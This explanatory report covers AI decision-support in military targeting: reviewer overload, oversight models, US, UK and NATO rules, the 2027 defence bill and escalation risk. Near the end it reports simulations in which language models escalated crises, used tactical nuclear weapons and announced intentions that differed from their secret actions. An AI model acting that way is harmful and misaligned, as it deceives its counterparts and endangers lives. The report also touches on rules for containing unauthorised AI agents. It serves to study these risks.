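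A reviewer can refuse a bad target but cannot choose a better one that the software has left out. Talbert calls this the triage trap. It differs from automation bias because the commander sees only the target the software ranks highest, rather than seeing several and giving that one too much weight.

In Talbert's example from a training exercise, an AI system watching hotel cameras failed to track a man who left by a side exit in a simple disguise with his head lowered. It ranked that camera's feed below others that seemed more promising. After another sensor suggested he had left, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised him by his uneven walk.

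Talbert proposes that military doctrine require software to show alternative targets, competing explanations or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. Examining the alternatives properly would take much longer. With two extra options for each of the 1,000 recommendations, reviewers would have less than five minutes per option. Traditional planning gets some of this variety from its staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes it as having built-in checks because it involves many planners with different expertise.

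Annett and Giordano (2026), of the US National Defense University, argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that a human decision at the end of the cycle comes far too late. By then, software may have positioned forces and prioritised targets in ways that leave the person few choices. Having people approve every intermediate step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive. They would instead have commanders build their intent into the software beforehand, as constraints and weights.

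Their article in Breaking Defense explains this with the mathematics of frequencies. Things that change slowly, such as the goal of a mission, have low frequencies, and quick reactions to local events have high ones. *A(f)* is the system's activity at each frequency, *W(f)* is the weight that human rules give it, and *S(f)* is the behaviour that results. In its simplest form:

S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

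If the weight is 1 at low frequencies and 0.2 at high ones, the system keeps to its goal and reacts only weakly to sudden events. When a bus full of civilians drives into view, a commander might want the system to react strongly and hold less firmly to its goal.

The model is closer to an analogy than a working design. Annett and Giordano do not explain how an instruction such as "keep the town's water supply running" becomes a number, and they report no tests. They also define *S(f)* as the system's actual behaviour in the text but as supervisory constraints in the caption to their graph.

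Constraints and weights can also lead to very different decisions. Suppose software gives a target 10 points for military value, subtracts two for each expected civilian death, and recommends striking any target with a score above zero. It would recommend a strike expected to kill three civilians, or nine if the target's military value were 20. A constraint against any strike expected to kill a civilian would block both. The people who set the weights therefore decide how much harm is acceptable, perhaps months in advance and without knowing the target.

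*Losing the Loop* (2026), a two-part essay by Annett and Giordano, describes how human judgement moves away from the point of action as systems become more autonomous. The second part matches five levels of autonomy with forms of oversight.

| Level | What the system does | The person's role | Oversight required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data and makes recommendations | Decides directly | Interpret and check the output |
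| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes plans | Decides, with structured reliance on AI | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Oversees and can intervene | Fixed points for intervention and compulsory reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Chooses and carries out actions within a set mission | Designs and authorises the system beforehand | Built-in ethical constraints and clear accountability |
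| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex environments | Oversees strategy, away from the moment of action | Institutional control, testing before deployment and limits in doctrine |

A force could move a system between levels according to risk, with compulsory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds. If 100 of the 1,000 cases crossed a threshold, reviewers could spend 144 minutes on each, while the other 900 would depend on choices made earlier. This is a form of tiered review and has the same weakness, because it depends on where the threshold is set, which Annett and Giordano do not specify. Their definition of meaningful involvement is also broad enough to include authority over a system's design, even if nobody can intervene in an attack.

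### Responsibility, testing and training

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend its directive on autonomous weapons to decision-support systems. Each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force would have one named person in the chain of command accountable for it. The military would also keep logs and readable traces of the software's reasoning.

Making an officer accountable for targeting decisions doesn't give the officer more time to make them. One officer accountable for all 1,000 targets on a 12-hour shift would have 43 seconds for each. Accountability would be fairer, and probably more effective, if it also covered the commander who decides how many targets the unit must process. The model of extended meaningful human control from Amoroso and colleagues is consistent with this approach. It combines software designed around human limits with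 training and a clear division of responsibility, from the system's design through to its use.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also recommend research on reliability, including tests in simulated battles where time is short and a conflict could escalate. The acquisition standards they propose would require systems to resist tampering, and could require suppliers to provide faithful reasoning traces and disclose the limits of what people can interpret. Better software would send fewer bad targets to reviewers, but a trace that takes three minutes to read uses about a fifth of the 14.4 minutes available for each target.

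Another proposal is to make legal reviews of decision-support software mandatory. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* warns that programs such as Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass a formal review, because the harm comes mainly from how forces use them, including how fast and at what scale. One remedy would be to approve a system only up to a stated number of recommendations for each person reviewing them.

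Both groups would train people to understand how the software fails. Amoroso and colleagues also want the training to encourage scepticism, since knowing how to operate the software does not help a reviewer recognise a bad recommendation.

### The "Chocolate Factory" objection

In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, the second essay in a series completed in 2024, US Army War College professors Hill and Gerras argue that human approval will break down in high-intensity war whatever the rules require. The title refers to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they cannot wrap every chocolate, so they hide the rest in their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

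Hill and Gerras expect something similar in war, where large numbers of sensors and autonomous weapons will require more decisions than people can make. Each delay will leave the next decision more out of date. Asking for help will not work when everyone is overloaded, and giving up goes against military culture, so people will improvise in at least three ways.

Reviewers may bundle decisions. If 20 reviewers grouped 1,000 targets into 50 packages of 20, and one reviewer spent 20 minutes on each package, they would finish in 50 minutes. The log would show 50 reviews of 20 minutes each, but each target would have received an average of one minute of review.

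They may also defer to the software. Hill and Gerras quote a user of Lavender who claimed to have "zero added value as a human". *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), a paper on AI agents in organisations, predicts that when decisions arrive much faster than people can verify them, people will keep approving them as a formality and judge by substitutes for real understanding. In targeting, a confidence score could become such a substitute.

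Or they may change the software's settings without permission. They could lower a decision's priority, hide details to speed up the decision, or let the software handle more cases alone. In the tiered system, relabelling 100 hard cases as simple would save 4,000 minutes.

These shortcuts can become routine because they solve an immediate problem, but in a tightly connected system, a small change may cause a larger failure elsewhere. People would appear to be in control throughout, but machines would make most of the decisions. Hill and Gerras conclude that AI that uses lethal force without human intervention is probably inevitable. In the series' final essay (2024), they urge the United States to lead in developing it and to pursue arms control at the same time.

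### Can anyone slow the conveyor belt?

The prediction fits much of the evidence on time pressure. In the alien experiment, for instance, hurried people accepted more bad advice. But Hill and Gerras assume that decision-makers cannot slow the pace of decisions, and commanders sometimes can. In Gaza, the reported pressure came from superiors, so a commander could have reduced it by asking for fewer targets.

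This makes the objection strongest against approval and vetoes, which don't limit the number of recommendations. A cap deals with the cause of the overload, but it would have to count targets instead of approvals to prevent several targets from being bundled into one approval. The software could also require a second person's agreement to change its settings, and record each change.

Hill and Gerras would reply that a slower force loses. War Room, the college's online journal, introduces their podcast with the line "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose." That is plausible when a swarm of drones is approaching a base, but much less so when the target is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow. Talbert would therefore let missile defence run at machine speed but slow down deliberate strikes, where questions of law and escalation matter most.

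Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, at the same college, disagree with Hill and Gerras. In War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, they draw on many wargames to argue that AI can help control forces but cannot take over command. They worry that machines will rush people into tactically efficient but strategically disastrous decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds a legal objection, arguing that a force which deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for failing to take precautions.

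Removing people from the decision would not eliminate the errors they are supposed to catch, either. An autonomous system that relied on the old database entry for the Minab school would have used the same wrong label.

Hill and Gerras think an AI designed to weigh risks to people might make more compassionate choices than a person using software built only for decision support. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others that found decision-makers saw job applicants as less human when told that an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected them. If reviewers regard targets in the same way, supervising AI could make them less careful. This worry is reasonable, but hiring is very different from choosing whom to attack, so the effect needs testing with military reviewers.

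### What evidence would settle the dispute?

Hill and Gerras call for rigorous, fair testing instead of speculation. A force could randomly assign similar crews to ordinary approval, capped approval or tiered review, and compare them with AI working alone. It could then raise the load in a simulated battle from 200 recommendations a day to 1,000 and then 2,000. Evaluators could plant errors and count how many bad targets each arrangement stopped. They should also count the legitimate targets that escaped during delays, because commanders are unlikely to accept a cap that makes them lose the battle, even if it prevents every error.

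If Hill and Gerras are right, crews would find ways around the cap, and AI alone would eventually attack fewer wrong targets than the crews did. If their critics are right, capped crews would keep catching errors as the load grew, and the delays would rarely change who won. The planted errors should include outdated records that mislead the AI as well as people. Otherwise the test would favour the AI by leaving out mistakes it cannot detect.

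Reviewers cannot be judged only by how often they reject recommendations, because a rejection rate of 1 per cent could mean either that the software is nearly always right or that reviewers approve almost everything. If reviewers also caught 32 of 36 planted errors, the first explanation would be more likely, whereas catching only four would make the second more likely.

Records from real operations could show how much time was spent on each target, how many approvals were bundled and whether any settings were changed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee has backed a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would be more useful if each entry included the reviewers' workload at the time and whether a person caught the mistake. For now there is little direct evidence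 for either side. Kahn and colleagues describe behavioural research on automation bias in military settings as limited. The published results of the US Air Force's planning experiments cover the speed and quality of plans, but not how many planted errors crews catch as their workload rises.

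## What do national laws and military rules require?

Caps on targets, tiered reviews and required pauses are still mostly proposals. But commanders already have legal duties before every attack, and some of those duties take time.

### The duties that take time

The fullest list of precautions is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It applies to the people who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, so it would cover a staff planning to bomb a warehouse that may hold artillery shells.

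| Duty | What the staff would do | What determines the time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | Compare recent images and look for independent evidence of shells | How old and how clear the evidence is |
| Take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods | Compare bombs, angles and times of day | How many options are available |
| Refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | Estimate who would be nearby and how much the shells matter | How well the staff know the area |
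| Cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive | Keep watching until the bomb lands | How long the weapon takes to arrive |
| Warn civilians if the attack may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit | Send a warning and give people time to leave | How quickly people can move |

The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* also requires feasible precautions.

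None of these duties sets a fixed time. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The law therefore requires a crew with a rocket coming towards them to do only the checking they can, which is very little.

The duties can still imply a minimum review time in a particular case. Suppose an analyst needs 20 minutes to compare images of a warehouse, choosing a bomb takes five minutes and estimating the harm from that bomb takes ten. A second officer can do the last two jobs while the analyst works, so a careful team needs 20 minutes. If the warehouse will still be there tomorrow, all of these checks are feasible, and a team that approves the strike in 20 seconds has skipped a check it could have done.

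If the target is a truck that will leave in 12 minutes, the team cannot finish the check. The law may excuse this, but the team still has to decide what to do about the remaining doubt. In cases of doubt, the protocol treats people as civilians and buildings normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, as civilian. Lack of time can therefore be a reason to let the truck go.

States disagree about how much doubt requires a commander to presume civilian status. Britain's declaration applies the rule on persons only when "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and adds that the rule does not override the duty to protect troops. The United States long resisted a presumption of civilian status, but in 2023 the Pentagon revised its manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information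 indicates otherwise. Neither formula gives a percentage, so an officer can't determine from a confidence score of 94 per cent alone whether to treat a person or object as civilian.

Faster software could make these duties more demanding. Lawyers judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time. If a program can compare a target's coordinates with a list of schools in two seconds, it becomes very hard to argue that the comparison was not feasible, or that a warning already in the database was not reasonably available.

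The case is harder when a force lacks time to review targets because of the pace it chose. Human Rights Watch does not accept this as an excuse, but a commander might reply that the pace was a military necessity because a slower campaign would have given the enemy time to disperse. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal offers some support for Human Rights Watch's position. It wrote in 2000 that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. On that reasoning, the duty begins well before anyone looks at an individual target, and a commander who orders 1,000 targets a day with enough reviewers for only 720 may already have breached it. But the committee was writing about intelligence, not the number of reviewers, and it also wanted commanders to have some discretion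 over how they use their resources.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the protocol requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to check whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. No treaty requires the United States to carry out these reviews, but US policy has required them since the 1970s.

Lawyers review a weapon before it is used in battle, so they can spend weeks on the review. They might ask how accurately a bomb falls and what its fragments do. For an autonomous weapon, they also need to know how it identifies targets and whether it can do so reliably where the force plans to use it.

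Article 36 applies less clearly to targeting software. A state could reasonably conclude that a program that ranks warehouses as targets is not a weapon, because the program causes no damage itself. The program might still fall under Article 36 as a "means or method of warfare", because it changes how the force chooses what to attack. A state that takes the narrower view could field the software without an Article 36 review.

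Even a thorough review depends on assumptions about use. Lawyers may approve a program on the understanding that ten analysts will each examine 20 recommendations a day, and a commander may later ask each of them to examine 200. The code would be the same, but the analysts would have a tenth of the time for each recommendation. Unless the approval specifies a workload, nobody would be obliged to send the program back to the lawyers. Updates cause a similar problem, since a supplier can retrain a model several times in the months a missile programme takes to change one part.

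### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. In mid-2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine still described the 2023 revision as the latest.

The directive mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association, the phrase has lacked a clear definition. That was partly deliberate. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, places and even functions of the same weapon. It also explained that a person can exercise judgement without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

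This flexibility makes sense for a ship's defences, where a captain's decision to switch on automatic fire may be the only human judgement there is time for. It is less useful to an officer with 200 targets in a queue, who can't tell from the phrase whether 14 minutes or 14 seconds is appropriate for each.

Other parts of the directive are more concrete. An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must stop or get operator input before continuing. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, and test it again after significant changes.

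Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this process for an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

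Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. One exemption covers human-supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against very fast or massed attacks. Another covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

### Why targeting software falls largely outside it

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon explains much of the gap. A weapon may find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator and help decide when to fire, and still count as semi-autonomous as long as the operator selects the target. Such weapons must follow the directive's general rules on design and testing but are exempt from the senior review.

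A separate program such as Maven is further removed from these rules because it is not a weapon system. It can nominate a building, list the aircraft within reach and pass on the order without meeting the definition of a system that attacks targets. Because the approving officer selects the target, the aircraft and its bomb stay in a less regulated category, whether the officer spent an hour on the decision or a few seconds.

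Other rules cover this software. In 2020, the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for all its AI. Under these principles, people should be able to trace how a system works and deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. Officers who use Maven remain bound by the law of war and their rules of engagement. But these rules do not require senior reviews of targeting software equivalent to the two that an autonomous weapon may need.

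### The House version of the 2027 defence bill

Two congressional committees tried to change the rules in 2026 through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets military policy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) observe in *The NDAA* that the bill is an obvious vehicle for AI legislation because Congress passes one almost every year. The act for 2026 had nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of them meant to speed up adoption.

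The House Armed Services Committee's version would address the gap in the directive by having the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09, or write new guidelines, to cover AI that helps "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, this would include operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons, and recommendations to attack. These activities cover much of the targeting cycle before the final order.

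Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". Clark said planners in the Iran war had gone beyond proposing how to destroy a given target and were asking AI to work out which targets were the right ones, what to attack them with and how to organise the strikes. Clark also thought it almost impossible to understand how the software reaches such a decision.

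Which programs need review would depend on how the Pentagon interprets "materially influence". A program that ranks buildings for attack clearly qualifies. One that predicts how much fuel will arrive at an airfield might too, because the fuel determines which targets the aircraft can reach. Under a broad reading, reviewers could spend their time on supply-planning software, but a narrow one could let a contractor avoid review by describing target-ranking software as a tool for displaying information.

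A process designed for weapons that take years to develop would also be a poor fit for AI tools like those that companies built in about two weeks in the Air Force's planning experiments. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supported oversight but worried about how quickly officials would loosen restrictions as the software improved. Officials could approve a program for a stated task and workload, let developers make minor changes freely, and require new tests when they change how it finds or ranks targets.

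### The Senate version

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. It started from autonomous weapons and military AI in general. The committee's Republican majority accepted text that largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Arms Control Association reports that the framework would write the directive's reviews into law, so that a future secretary of defence could not simply drop them. It would also spell out what human judgement requires in practice.

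| Senate requirement | What it could change | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision by human operators | Someone would have to follow what the system is doing | How many recommendations one person supervises |
| A way to intervene or terminate | An operator could stop an attack that has gone wrong | Whether the operator notices in time |
| Fail-safe mechanisms for manual control | A unit could carry on if the software failed | Whether staff can still do the work by hand |
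| Adequate monitoring data | Operators could see signs of a malfunction | Whether they have time to read the data |
| Records of target-selection data and logic | Investigators could trace how a building reached the list | How carefully anyone examined it |
| A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Units could learn from each other's errors | Whether units report errors that embarrass them |

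These requirements would make it easier to stop a bad strike and to investigate one afterwards. They don't include a minimum review time or a limit on targets per reviewer. The hypothetical unit with 20 reviewers could meet every requirement and still not have enough time to review 1,000 recommendations a day.

The committee also adopted the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", which appears in the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). The committee took substantial portions of this separate bill, written by Senator Mark Kelly. The bill would apply to any autonomous weapon "or artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, buys or operates. Wording this broad could cover a program like Maven. The bill would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise responsibility over the use of force. It defines the use of force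 as kinetic force against a target, so a cyberattack would probably fall outside that definition.

Holding an officer responsible for a decision doesn't give the officer more time to make it. "Ultimate human responsibility" would slow decisions only if the Pentagon interpreted it to include the time and information the officer needs.

Senator Adam Schiff's proposal, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), is more specific about the software. It would cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets or courses of action, and would require accountable individuals for each system. But it applies only to a "weapon system", so it might not cover a standalone planning program unless the Pentagon treated the program and the weapon as one system. The House wording avoids that problem because it is based on the decision that the software influences.

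The Senate committee's text would bar autonomy and AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of nuclear weapons. It leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed, so AI could still help draw up the list of targets from which a president chooses.

According to the Arms Control Association, the text largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology. The committee's full bill, U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), also has a section on creating a command for robotic and autonomous systems. Another section would set up shared services so that the whole department can use AI agents (programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks) "at scale and speed".

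Some of the bill's safeguards for AI agents are more detailed than those for people. By December 2027 the Pentagon would have to issue binding security standards on what agents may do, which data they may access and when someone can revoke their permissions. The standards would also cover how to detect and contain an agent that acts without authorisation. Another section would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects its troops' skills, which help determine whether a unit could take over by hand.

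Advocacy groups wanted firmer limits on lethal weapons. In a June letter to both committees, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to ensure that members of the armed forces hold final authority over the use of lethal autonomous weapons. That requirement would address weapons that fire on their own, but in a targeting cell that uses Maven, a person already has final authority over a strike.

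The two committee versions could complement each other, because the House text identifies the software that escapes review and the Senate text lists features that a reviewer could demand. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House had passed its version by mid-October, while the Senate's was still the committee draft. The House and Senate must agree on one text before either set of AI rules can become law.

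### Who would test the systems?

The Senate framework assigns much of the work to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon office that checks whether equipment works in realistic conditions. The office would have to ensure that the systems are robust enough to minimize failures and that they perform as expected against enemies who adapt.

In the same year, the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, as the Arms Control Association points out. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered its staff cut by about half in May 2025. If the office kept a third of its money and had twice as many systems to examine, it would have a sixth as much to spend on each one. Congress could also give the office the task without the money to do it, because funding comes from spending bills that are separate from the authorisation act.

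The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a later text of the defence bill dated 8 December, includes a section on deputy directors for the testing office and the availability of its annual reports. Public reports would help outsiders judge how well the software works, but deputies would not make up for missing engineers and test ranges.

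The kind of test matters as much as the budget. Testers can measure in a laboratory how often a program identifies a truck correctly. To find out whether people control the program, they would need to give a crew a wartime workload and plant errors for it to catch. That costs far more than running the software on stored images.

### What does Congress know?

Several recent laws require the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and to report regularly on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 defence act added a requirement to report waivers of the directive, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

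All three duties depend on the directive's categories. If a force uses AI to nominate 1,000 targets and an officer approves each one, there may be no autonomous weapon to report and no waiver to disclose. Legislators then have to ask for the information, as House Democrats did after the strike on the school in Minab.

On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). If the witnesses are right, asking officials whether a human approves every strike will not reveal much. In November, legal scholars were still urging members of Congress to ask the Pentagon how it uses AI for targeting and what protects civilians (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, *Questions for Congress*, 2026).

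It would be better to ask for the figures missing from official accounts of the Iran campaign, such as the time reviewers spent on each target and the share of targets they rejected. The Pentagon may want to keep these figures from an enemy, but it could give them to the defence committees in a classified briefing.

The Senate bill shows that Congress can demand this level of detail. The bill would require annual briefings on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, covering the number of daily users, the average length of their prompts, how often they ask a follow-up question and how long they spend on each training module. Legislators could use similar data on targeting software to tell whether approvals involve any real review.

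### Limits set by a supplier

A company can also restrict how a military uses its product. The best-known attempt led to a public dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to supply the Pentagon under a contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms of use restricted some applications. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. He did not object to partly autonomous weapons and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable.

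Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use Claude for either purpose, but that the law, not a contractor, should determine what the military may do. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. On the day of Trump's order, its competitor OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

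The Pentagon had a serious argument. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a commander who relies on a program in battle needs to know that its supplier will not withdraw it over a disagreement. But Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. With public rules this loose, a contract may be the only document that sets a firm limit. The supplier also knows a good deal about how its model fails.

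Anthropic's limit on weapons would have done little to control speed, because it concerned systems that select and attack targets on their own. A targeting cell could have used Anthropic's model to rank 1,000 buildings, with an officer approving each in seconds, without breaching the limit. A supplier could address this in a contract, for example by capping recommendations per reviewer, but might be unable to check compliance on a classified network.

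Competition also weakens any single company's terms. The Senate bill would have the Pentagon expand the number and variety of models on GenAI.mil, which would make the military less dependent on one supplier and make a supplier that insists on limits easier to replace. The bill would at least bring some openness by requiring the Pentagon to notify the defence committees, with reasons, within 30 days of adding a model to its plans for the platform or removing one.

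### Britain and NATO

British policy covers a wider category of systems than the US directive. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, set five principles for all its use of AI, including that people must be responsible for AI-enabled systems and understand them well enough for their role. In 2024 the ministry followed it with JSP 936, a directive on making AI dependable that applies across defence. JSP 936 therefore covers software that recommends targets, whether or not the software counts as a weapon.

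Britain rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase is about as flexible as "appropriate levels of human judgment", and for a similar reason. The 2022 policy gives the example of a ship attacked by hypersonic missiles, which may need defences that fire faster than a person can react. Human involvement would then have to come earlier, through design, testing and limits on use.

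NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, much like the termination requirement in the Senate text. The principles cover decision support as well as weapons, but NATO cannot enforce them as law, and each member applies them through its own rules.

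| | Does it cover targeting software? | Standard for the human role | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Largely not, if the software is separate from a weapon | Appropriate levels of human judgement | Binding on the Pentagon, which can revise or waive it |
| British policy and JSP 936 | Yes | Context-appropriate human involvement | Binding within the ministry |
| NATO principles | Yes | Human responsibility and the ability to disengage | A political commitment |

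Neither the British nor the NATO principles set a review time. Because the principles apply broadly, someone has to consider the risks of targeting software, but they may still decide that a quick approval is enough.

These differences matter more now that allies share tools. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System for its operational command. A British officer there may see a target that an American analyst nominated from an American database. Britain's treaty duty to do everything feasible to verify the target applies to that officer, who may have no access to the original intelligence and no control over how fast recommendations arrive. Before an operation, allies could agree what evidence must accompany each target and how much time the receiving staff must have to check it. An officer from any of the countries could then send back a recommendation that came without that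 evidence or time.

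## How can rival states keep fast systems from escalating a crisis?

Allies can agree before an operation how long their officers need to check a target, but rivals rarely have such an agreement. Each rival may take people out of its decisions because it fears the other will do so first. If both do, a small incident could escalate before either government finds out what happened.

### How two fast systems can escalate

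Suppose two states fly drones along a disputed border, and a navigation error sends one across. The other state's air defence switches on the radar that guides its missiles. Software on the drone's side classifies the radar as an attack and jams it. The air defence fires at the jammer, and the drone's side fires at the launcher. Each step follows rules that looked defensive to the people who wrote them. *Trust by Design?* (Marijan, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a neighbour mistakes a stray drone for the start of a wider attack.

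How far such an exchange goes depends on how strongly and how quickly each side responds. If every response is *r* times as strong as the one before and takes *d* seconds, then after *t* seconds:

strength of response = strength of first incident × r^(t ÷ d)

Suppose two states respond to each other in turn after an incident, and each response is 20 per cent stronger than the last. If people take ten minutes over each one, six responses fit into an hour, and the last is about three times as strong as the original incident. If software takes two seconds, 30 responses fit into a minute, and the last is about 237 times as strong. Real forces would slow down sooner, because missiles take time to fly and launchers run out of them. If each response were instead 20 per cent weaker than the last, the incident would fade within the same minute. Speed is most dangerous when the rules require a stronger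 response each time, because leaders then have no chance to change the rules.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises the argument that AI could cause "flash wars" of this kind. The term recalls the flash crash, a sudden fall in US share prices that shows how automated systems can amplify each other's actions and how a pause can help.

### The five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, a trader used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 index of US shares. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. Fast-trading firms were reselling contracts to each other, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. A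 person would probably have slowed down as the price fell.

According to official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45 pm, while those increasing theirs bought only about 50,000. The price fell 5 per cent within four and a half minutes.

At 2.45 and 28 seconds, the exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds. FIA, a trade body for the futures industry, explains that the pause lets traders submit new orders, which the exchange can match with the automatic sell orders already waiting. Buyers returned and prices stabilised, although far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with starting the recovery. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but a committee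 advising US regulators also thought the pause had worked well. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee warned that five seconds might not be enough if a big news event moved the market.

The exchange could impose this pause because every order for the contract passed through its computers and every trader had accepted its rules. Nobody has that kind of control over two rival armed forces. If one state switches off its air defences for five minutes while the other keeps attacking, it may lose them. A missile strike also can't be reversed, unlike the trades at absurd prices that exchanges cancelled after the crash.

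Five seconds was enough partly because many of the buyers used computers too. In a border incident, a leader would have to learn what had happened and order forces to stand down, which would take at least minutes. Finding the cause could take much longer. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates the regulators' main findings to 30 September, almost five months after the crash, although they had detailed trading records. Leaders in a crisis would have to act on much less information.

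States could build pauses into their own forces. Two neighbours might both program their border drones to withdraw and hold fire for ten minutes after any exchange of shots, unless attacked again. They would not need a shared operator, but each would have to believe that the other had used the same setting.

### What wargames and simulations have found

In a wargame that RAND, a US research organisation, ran for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems in order to show resolve, much as a government might move troops towards a border. Giving systems more autonomy is a risky way to send a message, because it takes people out of the decision just when an opponent may be looking for a way to calm things down. RAND expects machines to be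 worse than people at understanding such signals.

RAND described its work as exploratory. A single wargame can show that a route to escalation is plausible, but not how often real forces would take it.

More recent simulations use language models, which armed forces might consult. In a 2024 simulation by Rivera and colleagues, models led invented countries. Most escalated, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a fictional US-Chinese crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive.

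In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could be different. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. None chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

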